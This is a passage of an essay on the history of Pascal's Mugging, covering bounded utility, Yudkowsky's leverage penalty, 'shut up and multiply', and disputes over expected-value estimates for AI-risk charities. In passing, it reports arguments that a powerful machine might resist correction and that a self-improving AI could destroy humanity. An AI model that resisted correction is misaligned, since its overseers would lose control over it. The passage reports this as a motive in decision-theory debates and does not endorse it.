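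Two years later, de Blanc (2009) extended the result in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly, as AIXI does. If the agent's utility depends on its sequence of perceptions and has no computable ceiling or floor, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. De Blanc, who wrote the paper in association with the Singularity Institute, listed some ways to avoid this. The agent could value the world itself instead of its perceptions, in which case the proof no longer applies, though a similar one might. It could consider fewer hypotheses. It could also have an uncomputable utility function, since some of these are unbounded but still have finite expectations. De Blanc thought a bounded utility function might be the simplest choice.

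An agent can lack a best policy even when its utilities are well defined. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adapts AIXI to many kinds of utility function and includes an example in which the agent must eventually take a certain action but always does better by waiting one more step. The paper guarantees that a best policy exists only when utility is continuous, which it is not in this example.

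### An offer without a threat

Bostrom brought the puzzle to philosophers in 2009 with a three-page dialogue, also called *Pascal's Mugging*. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers Pascal a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, which contains 10 livres, the mugger will return the next day with double the value. Pascal refuses, even when the mugger raises the offer to ten times the value. He puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger promises 2,000 times the value. Pascal replies that a promise to bring 20,000 livres is much less believable than a promise to bring 100.

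The mugger then switches from money to happy days of life. Pascal agrees that 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000, that their value has no upper limit, and that they are worth no less if they come later. The mugger says he is an "Operator of the Seventh Dimension" who can deliver any finite amount of happiness. Pascal thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion (10^−15) that the mugger has such powers, and one in 10 quadrillion (10^−16) that he has them and will keep any promise he makes that night.

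The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so a promise of 10 quadrillion days would make the deal exactly fair. The mugger generously offers 1,000 quadrillion, or 10^18:

10^18 × 10^−16 = 100 expected days

Pascal gives up one day and gains 100 in expectation, so he hands over the wallet.

Bostrom's mugger offers Pascal a finite reward and doesn't threaten him, so Pascal can't blame the paradoxes of infinity or say that giving in would encourage extortion. Several of Yudkowsky's readers had made the extortion argument, saying that someone who pays anyone who names a big enough number will soon attract many more muggers. This is good advice for dealing with people, but it doesn't give Pascal a reason to refuse an offer made without a threat.

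The mugger's trick depends on getting Pascal to name a probability before hearing the reward. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, compares this to a game in which two players each name a number and the higher one wins, so few people would agree to go first. By this reasoning, Pascal should wait for the promise and lower his probability as the promise grows, just as he did with the money. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a 2010 LessWrong post, objects that a large sum of money is harder to find than a small one, whereas the same magic would deliver any number of happy days, so doubt about the magic doesn't obviously increase with the size of the promise.

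Yudkowsky was willing to give a random stranger less than one chance in 10^18 of having such powers, and at those odds Bostrom's numbers cause no problem. His own problem arises only when the stakes grow at least as fast as stacked exponents, as in a googolplex.

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue with a Pascal who now doubts larger promises more. He puts the chance of receiving x promised days at 1 ÷ (10^6 × (x + 1,000)), so any promise, however large, is worth less than a millionth of a day in expectation. But Pascal doesn't know how many days the mugger will promise, so he has to add up the possibilities, giving larger promises smaller probabilities. The total is tiny, so he seems to have no reason to hand over his wallet.

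The mugger's boss then arrives from the Seventh Dimension. She says that for any promise of x days, 2^x other muggers are silently promising the same. The extra muggers exactly offset the falling chance of a large promise, so the sum no longer converges. Pascal gives the story only a 1 in 10^18 chance of being true, but dividing a divergent sum by 10^18 leaves it divergent. He can adopt a harsher formula with 2^x in the denominator, but it works only until the mugger invents a more powerful boss. The mugger points out that Pascal is now choosing his probabilities to avoid paying.

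### Cancelling, ignoring and capping

Many of Yudkowsky's readers thought the remote possibilities would cancel out, since the mugger might kill 3^^^^3 people only if you *do* pay. One reader observed that typing QWERTYUIOP might also bring disaster to vast numbers of people in some outer universe, yet nobody worries about it, because it might just as easily save them.

Yudkowsky answered that these hypotheses have different descriptions, so a machine that calculated their probabilities would have no reason to get exactly the same number for each. A threat is also evidence, because people who say they will do something do it a little more often than people who say nothing. With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, even the slightest difference in probability would decide what the machine does. The difference could favour refusing, but then the machine would be refusing for an equally strange reason, and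 similar differences would govern the rest of its decisions.

Hiller and Hasan defend a more careful version. They argue that Pascal may discount the mugger's offer if keeping his wallet might lead to many similar rewards that nobody has pointed out to him. This seems reasonable for a person who can't compare such possibilities, but it is less reassuring for the designer of a machine that will try to compare them, because the possibilities would have to balance exactly.

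Another idea is to treat very small probabilities as zero. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, shows how to exploit a friend who ignores any chance of 1 in 20 or less. You offer him a game with a twenty-sided die in which he wins a penny on any roll from 1 to 19 and pays you "one bazillion dollars" on a 20. Because he ignores the chance of rolling a 20, he thinks he can't lose. The same trick works against a lower threshold if the die has more sides.

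What a threshold excludes also depends on how finely someone describes the outcomes. Every particular sequence of 100 coin flips has a probability of about 10^−30, so a rule that ignored anything below 10^−20 would ignore every possible result. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) still looks for a principled threshold, arguing that very small probabilities violate an unstated assumption of expected utility theory, but concedes that some arbitrariness remains. A slightly arbitrary rule may be fine for a person facing a stranger in an alley, but Yudkowsky wanted a rule he could program into a machine more capable than its designers, and he expected any local patch to fail once the machine was powerful enough to resist correction.

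Bounded utility solves the mathematical problem, as de Blanc showed. Suppose that the value of saving N people is

N ÷ (N + 10^12)

The value of saving N people keeps rising as N grows but never reaches 1. Saving a trillion people is worth 0.5, and saving 3^^^^3 people is worth almost exactly twice as much. Because the mugger can't raise the stakes above 1, a probability of 10^−301 makes the threat negligible.

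The ceiling has moral drawbacks. On this scale, saving a trillion people for certain is better than a 49% chance of saving any larger number. Bostrom's 10^38 future lives would be worth only about twice as much as a trillion lives, so the ceiling would undercut most of his argument in "Astronomical Waste" as well as the mugger's. Someone who wants to keep Bostrom's argument could raise the ceiling to the value of about 10^50 lives, which would still justify refusing a mugger whose claim has a probability of 10^−301. But a higher ceiling leaves more room for fanaticism. With this one, a 10^−49 chance of a reward near the ceiling would outweigh saving one person for certain. One of Yudkowsky's readers made the general point that if the best outcome is X times as valuable as an ordinary one, you are open to gambles with a probability of about 1/X.

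*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that an immortal agent might one day reach its utility ceiling, find that nothing it did made any further difference, and sit still until it starved. That would be true of an agent whose utility stops rising at some point, but an agent with the formula above always prefers more, though eventually only very slightly. The essay's other objection, that nobody knows where to put the ceiling, is harder to answer. A limit that suits today's population might be absurd if humanity kept growing.

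Michael Vassar, another participant in these discussions, suggested that counting identical lives only once would provide a natural ceiling. The number of distinct human minds is finite and far below 3^^^^3, so most of the mugger's victims would have to be duplicates. A reader replied that the mugger could threaten "3^^^^3 units of disutility" instead of deaths. This defeats Vassar's suggestion only if utilities can be that large, which someone with bounded utility can deny. Philosophers have since proved that every general way of handling such gambles has some consequence that most people would reject, so a ceiling is not the only approach with drawbacks.

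### Charging for computing time

The Solomonoff prior depends on a program's length but not on its running time or memory use. Simulating 3^^^^3 people would take at least 3^^^^3 steps. If the prior probability also fell in proportion to running time, it would fall as fast as the stakes rose.

In his original post, Yudkowsky considered assigning lower probabilities to hypotheses that take more computation, and called this "a hack". Such a penalty would affect a machine's beliefs about everything, including physics. Calculating every particle in a universe takes vastly more work than roughly imitating what one person sees, so the machine might conclude that the galaxies are "tiny lights on a painted backdrop". It would also have trouble believing in quantum mechanics, which takes a great deal of computation to simulate, however well the theory matched experiments.

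### The leverage penalty

According to *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, Robin Hanson wrote the most influential reply in the comments under Yudkowsky's post. Hanson suggested that a situation that really does involve enormous numbers of people probably has little to do with what any random person claims to be able to bring about. Yudkowsky at first took this for an arbitrary penalty on large numbers of victims, but then saw a reason for it. If 3^^^^3 people exist, they can't all have sole control over one another's lives, so almost none of them can be the one who decides what happens to the rest.

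Suppose that N people exist and one of them controls the fate of the rest. The chance that you are that person is 1/N before you have looked at any evidence about your own position. The expected number of lives that depend on you is then

(1/N) × N = 1

The mugger gains nothing by raising the number of victims, N, from a million to 3^^^^3, because the chance that you are in a position to decide their fate shrinks exactly as fast as the stakes grow. Yudkowsky allowed for up to ten people sharing the responsibility and up to ten decisions of similar weight affecting each person's fate. This raises the chance to at most 100/N, so multiplying it by N gives at most 100, however large N is. He called this reduction in probability a leverage penalty, to distinguish it from the Solomonoff prior's penalty for complexity.

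The leverage penalty alone doesn't make all the sums converge. If each possible number of lives contributes 1 to the total, the total is infinite, because there are infinitely many such numbers. The penalty also invites haggling. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a customer who gives the mugger a probability of exactly 1/3^^^3 calculates that the offer is worth one life in expectation for five dollars, then bargains the mugger down to a penny for a five-hundredth as many lives.

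Yudkowsky therefore combined the two penalties. A hypothesis K bits long that gives you control over N lives contributes about

2^−K × (1/N) × N = 2^−K

These contributions shrink as hypotheses get longer, and in Solomonoff's scheme their sum is finite.

A penalty based on the number of people affected misses cases that involve only one person. *Tactics against Pascal's Mugging* notes that the mugger could threaten a single person with suffering 3^^^3 times as intense as usual, and Bostrom's mugger offers all the happy days to Pascal himself. Yudkowsky tried to cover such cases by replacing people with "causal nodes", the individual events in a network of causes. Very few events can each control a vast number of others, whether those others belong to many lives or to one extremely long life. The argument still requires the network to be finite. If the universe contains infinitely many people,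 1/N has no useful meaning and everybody might control somebody else's fate.

### Disbelief under an open sky

*Pascal's Muggle* takes its title from the Harry Potter books, in which a Muggle is a person without magic. A mugger offers to save a googolplex lives in return for payment. The main character, the Muggle, applies the leverage penalty and replies that the chance of this is about one in a googolplex. The Muggle still refuses to pay after the mugger's clothes turn into robes filled with tiny galaxies, a gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky, and people in the next street start screaming.

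The arithmetic supports the Muggle's refusal. Overcoming a prior probability of one in a googolplex takes more than a googol bits of evidence. Yudkowsky estimates that the brain receives about a megabit of visual information per second, or roughly 3 × 10^15 bits over a century. It would always be more likely that the Muggle's neurons had rearranged themselves by chance to fake the whole scene than that five dollars would save a googolplex lives. No possible experience could make that claim credible, even though the Muggle is willing to believe that the mugger runs the universe.

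Some days later, a colleague of the Muggle's finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. If the equations are right, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people. People alive today could then affect a googolplex lives by causing or preventing a disaster. The Muggle's rule was meant to deal with a con artist, but it now requires the Muggle to reject a well-supported theory of physics because of what the theory implies about the future.

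Yudkowsky then found that the rule leads to more sensible behaviour than this. Suppose that the gap in the sky is a billion times likelier if the mugger is honest. The probability rises from 1/N to 10^9/N, and the expected number of lives saved becomes

(10^9/N) × N = 10^9

A billion expected lives are well worth five dollars, so someone who applies the penalty consistently should pay. The decision depends on the strength of the evidence, not on the number the mugger names. Yudkowsky remained uneasy because this person would pay while almost perfectly certain that the money would do no good.

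If Yudkowsky saw the sky open, he would decide that his starting probability had been a mistake. A person with limited computing power can't work out every consequence of their beliefs in advance, so strong evidence for something they thought practically impossible is a good reason to check the original calculation. The mugger objects that if such a sight would convince Yudkowsky, he must already give the story a high enough probability to justify paying. Yudkowsky replies that he has to actually see the evidence, since anybody can ask him to imagine it. He admits that this isn't logically coherent, but excuses it by the same limit on computing power.

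This is a believable account of how sensible people change their minds, but he acknowledged that he hadn't specified it precisely enough for a machine. Some readers also objected to the penalty itself. They argued that probabilities should describe the world, so adjusting them because the resulting decisions look bad is a mistake, and changing the utility function would be more honest. Yudkowsky had no better candidate, and he edited his post to relabel the problem from "semi-open" to "wide-open".

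### Humanity's own leverage

The leverage penalty seems to count against the view that people alive today could decide the fate of the galaxies. *Pascal's Muggle* puts the future at very roughly 10^80 centuries of life, and about 10^11 humans have lived so far. With some allowance for shared responsibility, the prior probability of belonging to the small group that decides this future is around 10^−68.

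About 226 bits of evidence can overcome this, and Yudkowsky thought that looking around a room provides enough. If the universe is what it appears to be, only about 10^11 of its 10^80 centuries of life contain experiences like ours, so having them is strong evidence of being an early human. Being one of the perhaps 10,000 people who make a major contribution to saving the future is less likely by only a further factor of ten million. He concluded that stakes of 10^80, unlike 3^^^3, cause no trouble for ordinary reasoning.

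Our surroundings would look the same if we lived in a simulation. A later civilisation might run many simulations of its ancestors, and the people inside them would have the experiences of early humans without any power over the galaxies. The leverage penalty barely lowers the probability that we are in such a simulation, but it lowers the probability that we are the original humans by a factor of 10^68. Yudkowsky had earlier argued that, after a moderate amount of evidence, the penalty makes it most likely that we are simulated.

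Yudkowsky aimed this argument at Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, who answered the mugger by distrusting rough estimates of very large effects. Yudkowsky argued that if Karnofsky wanted to use the leverage penalty against existential risk charities, he would have to accept its other consequences. One was that the best charity might make life pleasant for whichever simulated people the simulators found most interesting, for example by paying for better meals at decision theory conferences. Yudkowsky expected Karnofsky to reject this conclusion, and thought that anyone who did should also reject the penalty.

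By 2013 Yudkowsky had softened his position. He wrote in *Pascal's Muggle* that the penalty doesn't require believing in a simulation when the stakes are only 10^80, and he treated whether our experiences are evidence for one as a separate problem. Simulations would reduce our influence but not necessarily make it small. If each early human had 10^20 simulated versions, the chance of being an original would be about 10^−20, and the expected stakes would fall from 10^80 centuries of life to 10^60, still more than Bostrom's highest estimate.

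## "Shut up and multiply": large numbers in appeals to donors, 2007–2011

Yudkowsky refused to pay the mugger, but he didn't conclude that people should trust their feelings over arithmetic. Later in October 2007, he published "Torture vs. Dust Specks" on Overcoming Bias. He asked readers to choose between one person being tortured for fifty years and 3^^^3 people each getting a dust speck in the eye that irritates them for a moment. Yudkowsky wrote only that he thought the answer was obvious.

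Yudkowsky meant that the torture was obviously the better choice, though many readers found it obvious that the specks were. If harms to different people add up, 3^^^3 specks are far worse than fifty years of torture, even if the torture is 10^30 times as bad as one speck. Someone who prefers the specks has to say either that a speck does no harm at all or that some harms never add up to a torture, however many people suffer them.

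In "Circular Altruism" (January 2008) he argued that the second answer is hard to hold consistently. Almost everyone would rather see one person tortured for fifty years than a googol people (10^100) tortured for fifty years less one second. The comparison can be repeated, each time shortening the torture by a second and multiplying the victims by a googol, and each time torturing the smaller group seems the better choice. Fifty years is about 1.6 billion seconds, so removing them one at a time gives a number of victims with about 160 billion digits. That is far smaller than 3^^^3, which leaves room for further steps that gradually reduce the last second of pain to a dust speck. Anyone who accepts every step but still prefers the specks to the torture has circular preferences.

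Someone can avoid choosing torture by rejecting one of the steps in the chain. They can hold that below a certain severity, no number of small pains outweighs a larger one, though it is awkward to explain why the line falls between one second and the next. In the 1990s, the philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin had used similar chains to question whether A must be worse than C whenever A is worse than B and B is worse than C.

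The dilemma contains no probabilities, but "Circular Altruism" applied the same lesson to gambles. In its example, you can either save 400 lives for certain or take a 90% chance of saving 500 and a 10% chance of saving nobody. Yudkowsky reported that most people choose the certain 400, although the gamble saves 450 on average. If you describe the first option as letting 100 people die for certain, most people prefer the gamble. He told readers to "shut up and multiply" if they felt that gambling with lives was wrong. The phrase adapts a physicists' joke about quantum mechanics, "shut up and calculate", and it became a slogan on LessWrong.

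### The oil-soaked birds

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence against intuition was a survey that the economist William Desvousges and five colleagues published in 1992. Shoppers in Atlanta read that migrating waterfowl were dying in uncovered oil ponds, and said how much they would pay for nets to prevent it. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so people offered about a tenth more to save a hundred times as many birds.

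The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues suggested that a person pictures one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and names a price based on how that image makes them feel. The number of birds has little effect on the price. If people respond in the same way to 3^^^3 victims, or to 10^38 future lives, they can't use their feelings to judge how much is at stake.

The survey is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Exxon funded the research after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when governments were using such surveys to decide what polluters should pay. The economist Michael Hanemann pointed out in 1994 that the questionnaire also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the whole population. Shoppers who paid attention to the percentages had little reason to change their answers. In 1997 Richard Carson, another economist, reviewed the studies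 that had tested for the effect and found that in most of them people offered more money to save more. There is also no reason to expect the offers to rise in proportion, because a shopper who would give $80 for 2,000 birds may not have $8,000 for 200,000.

So people do notice quantity, though usually not enough. Multiplying corrects this mistake, but it doesn't correct a badly guessed probability. A feeling that the answer is absurd may be the only warning that an input is wrong, and Yudkowsky had relied on that feeling when he kept his five dollars.

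### The Lifespan Dilemma

He showed how far the rule could lead in "The Lifespan Dilemma", posted on LessWrong in September 2009. In it, you have an 80% chance of living 10^(10^10) years. Omega, an imaginary being who always keeps its word, offers to swap this for a 79.99992% chance of living 10^(10^(10^10)) years, and charges a penny. Your chance falls by one part in a million, but the new lifespan is so long that the old one is negligible by comparison. If you accept, Omega makes another offer on the same terms.

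If you accept every offer because each looks like a good trade, then after a million offers you have spent $10,000 and your chance of a long life has fallen to 29%. After a hundred million, that chance is about 3 × 10^−44, so you will almost certainly get none of those years.

You can stop only by turning down an unimaginably longer life because your odds would fall by a millionth. A person with bounded utility would do this once the value of her expected lifespan was within about a millionth of the maximum, since no extension could then make up for the lower odds. Somebody who thinks that twice as many good years are always twice as good has no such stopping point. Yudkowsky, who had chosen the torture, wrote that he found this conclusion much harder to accept.

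### Eight lives per dollar

The best-known calculation in support of donating to the Singularity Institute used a probability of several percent, rather than odds like these, and counted only people alive today.

The institute held its yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, in New York in October 2009. According to the programme in *Singularity Summit 2009*, Anna Salamon, one of the institute's newest researchers, gave the first talk after the introduction. In that talk, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, she argued that an AI able to improve itself would probably destroy humanity unless its designers had given it the right goals beforehand. She also gave the last talk of the conference, "How much it matters to know what matters: A back-of-the-envelope calculation".

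The New Atlantis (2009), reporting from the audience, noted a 7% risk from AI and about 7 billion lives affected, and guessed that she meant a 7% chance of the world ending. That guess was probably wrong. A LessWrong user who adopted her figures soon afterwards listed four of them:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Humanity builds advanced AI before something else destroys it | 80% |
| The AI kills us | 80% |
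| People manage to create safeguards | 40% |
| Current work is what saves us | 30% |

The first two steps give a 64% chance of catastrophe. All four multiplied give 7.7%, so the 7% seems to be the chance that work already under way prevents extinction. Multiplying 7% by 7 billion people gives about 500 million lives.

Salamon then divided the total by the effort involved. A reader who checked the video posted her words under a fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute (2011). She said that half a day of work saves about 800 lives, and "Per $100 of funding, also something like 800 lives". Her slide showed the figure too. The funding estimate works out to eight lives per dollar, or 12.5 cents per life. In the same year GiveWell expected VillageReach, a charity that improves vaccine delivery in Africa, to save lives for under $1,000 each. Salamon's estimate was about 8,000 times as many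 lives per dollar.

Dividing 500 million lives by eight lives per dollar gives about $60 million, so her result implies that all the relevant work would cost roughly that much. Eight lives per dollar is also an average, so if the first few million dollars pay for the most useful research, a further $100 saves fewer than 800 lives.

Salamon's calculation doesn't require a view about future generations. She had mentioned humanity's possible descendants in her opening talk, but she left them out of the calculation, which made it acceptable to people who reject the total view. Her result is large because she thought a small group of researchers had about a one-in-thirteen chance of saving everybody. Objections to fanaticism don't apply, so a sceptic has to dispute that chance.

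She told the audience not to trust the calculation too much, because it contained many simplifications and rough estimates. More broadly, she argued that people should write down such estimates even when they are inaccurate, and work them out more carefully if the stakes look high. But she said that she had discussed the estimate with many people and that "the bargain seems robust". She thought the result might be ten times lower if AI developed gradually. The New Atlantis called the numbers "especially silly", and summed up her advice as thinking hard about the benefits and risks of AI and funding both AI research and the institute.

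As the number spread, it was repeated without its caveats. In September 2013 the blogger Alexander Kruel, a frequent critic of the institute, published it as "8 lives saved per dollar donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute" and attributed it to Salamon. His arithmetic was right, but the wording wasn't hers. Defenders also objected that her estimate covered work on AI risk in general, and the institute did only part of that work. Luke Muehlhauser, who by then ran the institute, said he didn't think the estimate was nearly as robust as she had claimed. Salamon agreed, writing that the issue seemed more complicated than it had in 2009, that her estimate of what a donation achieves was lower "though still high", and that she would no longer call a particular calculation robust.

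Her guesses were unusual mainly in their size. The philosopher Peter Singer had said in 2009 that $200 could save a life in a poor country, and by 2011 that figure had also proved badly wrong. Unlike hers, though, his figure was one researchers could check by counting deaths.

The institute's written appeals relied on other arguments. Its 2011 appeal offered to match donations up to $125,000, listed conferences and academic papers, and quoted the investor Peter Thiel, who called it "a very leveraged kind of philanthropy". It did not estimate how many lives a donation would save. An estimate came up in the comments, where Peter Wildeford wrote that he would give his money to the institute if the figure of eight lives per dollar was true. Another reader replied that a rough calculation with such an answer is probably wrong.

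The author of *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, a LessWrong post, had the same suspicion about a calculation of their own. The idea was to pay someone to persuade AI researchers to take safety seriously. The post assumed a 10% risk from AI, thought that 30% of researchers were careless but open to persuasion, and priced a graduate student's year at $100,000. Its formula has a further factor of 100 in the denominator:

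(0.1 × 0.3) ÷ (100 × $100,000) = 3 × 10^−9 per dollar

With 7 billion people alive, the post concluded that each dollar saves "a little over two" lives, though the correct answer is 21. The author found even two lives per dollar so high that they immediately listed what the model left out, starting with the fact that researchers work in groups, so no single researcher decides humanity's fate.

Some supporters were already persuaded. During the *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, a fundraising drive in December 2010, one donor gave $2,700, their entire bank balance, and promised to find more. Another reader asked how the donor would cope with an emergency.

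### A critic who accepted the arithmetic

In the summer of 2010, Paul Crowley used the slogan to argue for giving. Readers were discussing existential risk in the comments on a June post by GiveWell (2010), and Ian Turner asked what would happen if a charity that tried to reduce the risk "ended up bringing about the end of life". Crowley answered that a donor who believes in "shut up and multiply" doesn't need to be confident that a donation will help, as long as it lowers the risk on average.

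Jonah Sinick, a mathematics graduate student, recommended "Circular Altruism" to the readers of GiveWell, but he sided with Turner. That August he published four posts on LessWrong criticizing the Singularity Institute. Sinick took astronomical waste seriously, believed in shutting up and multiplying, and thought reducing existential risk was ultimately more important than aid to poor countries. He wanted a credible charity to do that work, and he didn't think the institute was credible.

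Sinick thought that the institute's influence on what people thought of existential risk, good or bad, mattered far more than its research. He thought Yudkowsky might put off people the cause needed by making extraordinary claims for the value of his own work without evidence to match. He also thought that another catastrophe would more likely than not come before a dangerous AI, and that the staff had greatly overestimated their ability to do good reliably. At one point he put the expected value of funding the institute near zero, but added that new evidence could quickly change his mind.

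In the last post, Sinick asked the institute to be more open and accountable, for instance by publishing a list of its mistakes as GiveWell did. Until then, he wrote, donors would do better to give to VillageReach or Stop TB, a tuberculosis charity. A commenter called this baffling, arguing that if the institute does harm on balance, even burning the money is better than donating it, so VillageReach is irrelevant, and that if the institute does any significant good, a donor who counts 10^38 future lives should prefer it to vaccines. Sinick accepted the point, removed the two charities, and advised donors to save their money in a fund until a trustworthy organisation came along.

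Another commenter used the slogan against Sinick, telling him to estimate how many lives the institute had saved so far, using pessimistic figures if he liked, do the same for VillageReach, "and then multiply them". A user called Larks offered a calculation.

### 10^18 lives per dollar

Larks deliberately chose assumptions far worse for the institute than he believed:

- Its lack of accountability makes it a million times less effective than it could be (10^−6).
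- Even the best charity of its kind can lower the chance that an advanced AI turns out hostile by only one in a billion (10^−9).
- The chance that anybody builds such an AI is also one in a billion (10^−9).
- A hostile AI sets humanity back by only a century, instead of ending its future.

He concluded that giving a dollar a year would save an expected 10^18 lives.

The three probabilities multiply to 10^−24. Bostrom estimated that a century's delay costs 10^38 lives, so the institute as a whole would save 10^14 lives. Spread over a budget of, say, $1 million, that is 10^8 lives per dollar, ten billion times fewer than Larks claimed. Ćirković's estimate of 5 × 10^46 lives per century gives 5 × 10^16 per dollar, which is still only a twentieth of Larks's figure.

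A hundred million lives for a dollar would of course be a better offer than any vaccine programme, so the error may seem harmless. But the answer depends heavily on who the future people are. Bostrom's estimate for ordinary human bodies was 10^23 people, and on that figure the same odds give

10^23 × 10^−24 = 0.1 lives

for the whole million dollars. VillageReach would save about a thousand people with that money, by GiveWell's estimate. Larks's odds were pessimistic enough to lose the argument unless most future people are computer simulations, an assumption he didn't list.

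Another reader objected to the discount rate of zero, writing that it "totally discredits your calculation" because it counts a possible person a hundred generations away as much as someone alive today. Larks replied that discounting at 5% a year over 300 years divides the total by only 2.3 million, too little to matter. His arithmetic was correct, but settling a supercluster would take far longer than 300 years, and at 5% a year, 10^18 lives about 850 years from now count as much as one life today. The critic himself thought 5% was much too high, since it makes the next generation count for a quarter as much as this one.

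Defenders of the zero rate answered that the risk of future people never existing belongs in the probabilities, where Larks had already allowed for it by assuming tiny chances. The same critic objected to counting someone who would otherwise never be born as a life "saved", since by that count paying people to have babies would also save lives. This objection returns to the dispute over the total view, which better estimates of the odds can't settle.

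Someone else called the calculation Pascal's Mugging, and said that people who get to make up the numbers can reach any conclusion they like. Larks answered that this doesn't apply to someone who makes up numbers against their own side. That is a fair reply about the numbers, but his critic pointed out that every choice about the calculation's structure had favoured the institute. It had no discounting, didn't count the resources that settling space would use up, and left out the possibility that the institute might make things worse. A billion-fold allowance in one factor can't correct for that last omission, because it changes the size of the result but not whether it is positive or negative.

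Another reader doubted that such an argument could persuade anyone, and thought it more likely to turn people against every cause justified by multiplying tiny probabilities by vast benefits. By then, Yudkowsky himself had advised against such appeals.

### The chance of making things worse

The strongest reply is that the calculation leaves out possible harm, an objection that larger stakes don't answer. If a donation has a tiny chance of saving 10^38 people, it may also have a tiny chance of dooming them. The institute could persuade talented researchers to abandon a useful line of work for a useless one. It could keep conscientious programmers busy with ethical puzzles while a reckless company builds the first advanced AI. One LessWrong commenter noted that nuclear disarmament carries a similar danger, since smaller arsenals might convince a leader that a surprise attack could succeed.

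Ordinary charities also have remote effects. A child saved by a vaccine might grow up to prevent a war. One reader concluded that anyone who takes tiny chances seriously has to count all of them, and expected that doing so would bring people back to common sense.

Yudkowsky answered the mugger's critics, reasonably, that such chances almost never cancel exactly. If a project has a 1% chance of working and a 0.8% chance of backfiring equally badly, the net effect is 0.2% in its favour, which is worth a great deal when everybody's life is at stake. But the case then depends on the difference between two guesses. If the true chance of backfiring is 1.2%, the donation does as much expected harm as it had seemed to do good, and no one in 2010 could estimate either chance to within 0.2 percentage points.

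The user who had copied out Salamon's probabilities ran into this problem. He gave a 20% chance that intelligence follows clean mathematical principles, and a 60% chance that it is a messy product of circumstance, as fitness is in evolution. He used her figures for the clean case and somewhat lower ones for the messy case, then weighted each case by its likelihood. By his own rounding, the chance that safety work would save humanity was 1.4% for clean AI and 1.8% for messy AI. Either figure alone makes the work look very worthwhile. But he thought that the institute was preparing for clean AI, and that discouraging work on messy AI would do harm if AI turned out messy. He decided that the most valuable thing to find out was which kind of AI was coming, and did not add his two results together.

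Carl Shulman, a researcher who worked on existential risk, proposed a way to put this uncertainty into a formula. Let one variable, D, describe whether the charity mostly helps or mostly harms, with an average at or near zero. Let another, S, describe the scale of its effects, which is always positive and occasionally enormous. If the two are independent, the expected value is

E(D × S) = E(D) × E(S)

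If the average of D is exactly zero, the expected value is zero for any finite scale S, whether a thousand lives or 10^38, but if the average is slightly above zero, the expected value grows with S. Bostrom's estimates of the size of the future affect only S, so a donor can't use them to determine whether D is positive.

For that, a donor needs the kind of evidence about the charity that Sinick had asked for. The blogger Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain, thought Sinick was asking too much of basic research, since nobody could have measured the Manhattan Project in "cities destroyed per year" while it was under way. A representative of the institute said that it very much wanted GiveWell's approval, but that GiveWell didn't know how to evaluate work on existential risk objectively, and "For that matter, neither do we, at least not directly".

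Sinick promised the institute $2,000 if GiveWell gave it two stars within a year, and said he would consider other criteria if GiveWell chose not to rate such charities. In 2014 he added a note to his post saying that he had explained himself badly and that his criticisms no longer applied to the institute. GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky was by then well known for a more general objection to any charity whose case rested on a rough estimate of enormous benefits.

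## GiveWell's objection to taking expected values literally, 2010–2013

Holden Karnofsky first stated his objection in August 2010, in the comments on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit*. Readers were discussing Paul Crowley's argument that a donor needs only a slight expected reduction in existential risk. Karnofsky accepted the argument taken literally, but saw "an enormous gulf" between it and the conclusion that existential risk charities are the best ones to support. He cared about future generations, and thought that lowering the odds of a planet-wide catastrophe by 1% would deserve a large investment. But it bothered him that most arguments for these charities would sound equally good whatever the facts were about the world, the project or the people running it.

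Nick Beckstead, then a philosophy graduate student, answered that a small chance of making a difference is normal when many people work towards one result. In some American swing states, a voter has roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and nobody would call voting there a Pascal's Mugging. If a person's efforts had the same chance of lowering existential risk by one percentage point, they would lower it by one in a billion on average (10^−7 × 10^−2 = 10^−9). Beckstead found it plausible that a lifetime of effective donations could do as much. He admitted the comparison was imperfect, because a voter can count on millions of others to vote, whereas few people were working on existential risk.

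With seven billion people alive, a one-in-a-billion reduction in extinction risk saves seven of them in expectation. GiveWell estimated at the time that VillageReach could save seven people for under $7,000. Beckstead's figure supports his claim that a donor who funds such a reduction isn't falling for Pascal's mugging, but a donor who counts only living people would probably do better by funding vaccines.

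Karnofsky replied that low probabilities didn't trouble him. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion early deaths if he trusted the numbers. By "Pascal's Mugging" he meant a case in which he had no sense of the probability, just a story "with no serious empirical grounding" and a huge claimed benefit. Beckstead thought people could set a minimum probability even then. Nobody knows how the copper market will do in 30 years, but he put the chance that it does really well at 1 in 1,000 or more, and he thought many existential risks had similar minimums. Karnofsky said he couldn't comfortably put the institute's chance of success above any threshold, not even 10^−(3^^^^3).

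Taken literally, this would make Karnofsky as hard to persuade as Yudkowsky's Muggle. He partly admitted the problem, saying he would give a higher probability only because his brain couldn't assign such a low one. He needed a reason to give ungrounded estimates little weight that didn't rely on absurdly small probabilities, and he offered one a year later.

### Explicit expected value

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky argued against what he called explicit expected value (EEV), which means ranking options by a rough calculated estimate without discounting for its unreliability. People who reason this way admit that their estimate combines several guesses, but they treat it as the expected value because they think it is as likely to be too low as too high.

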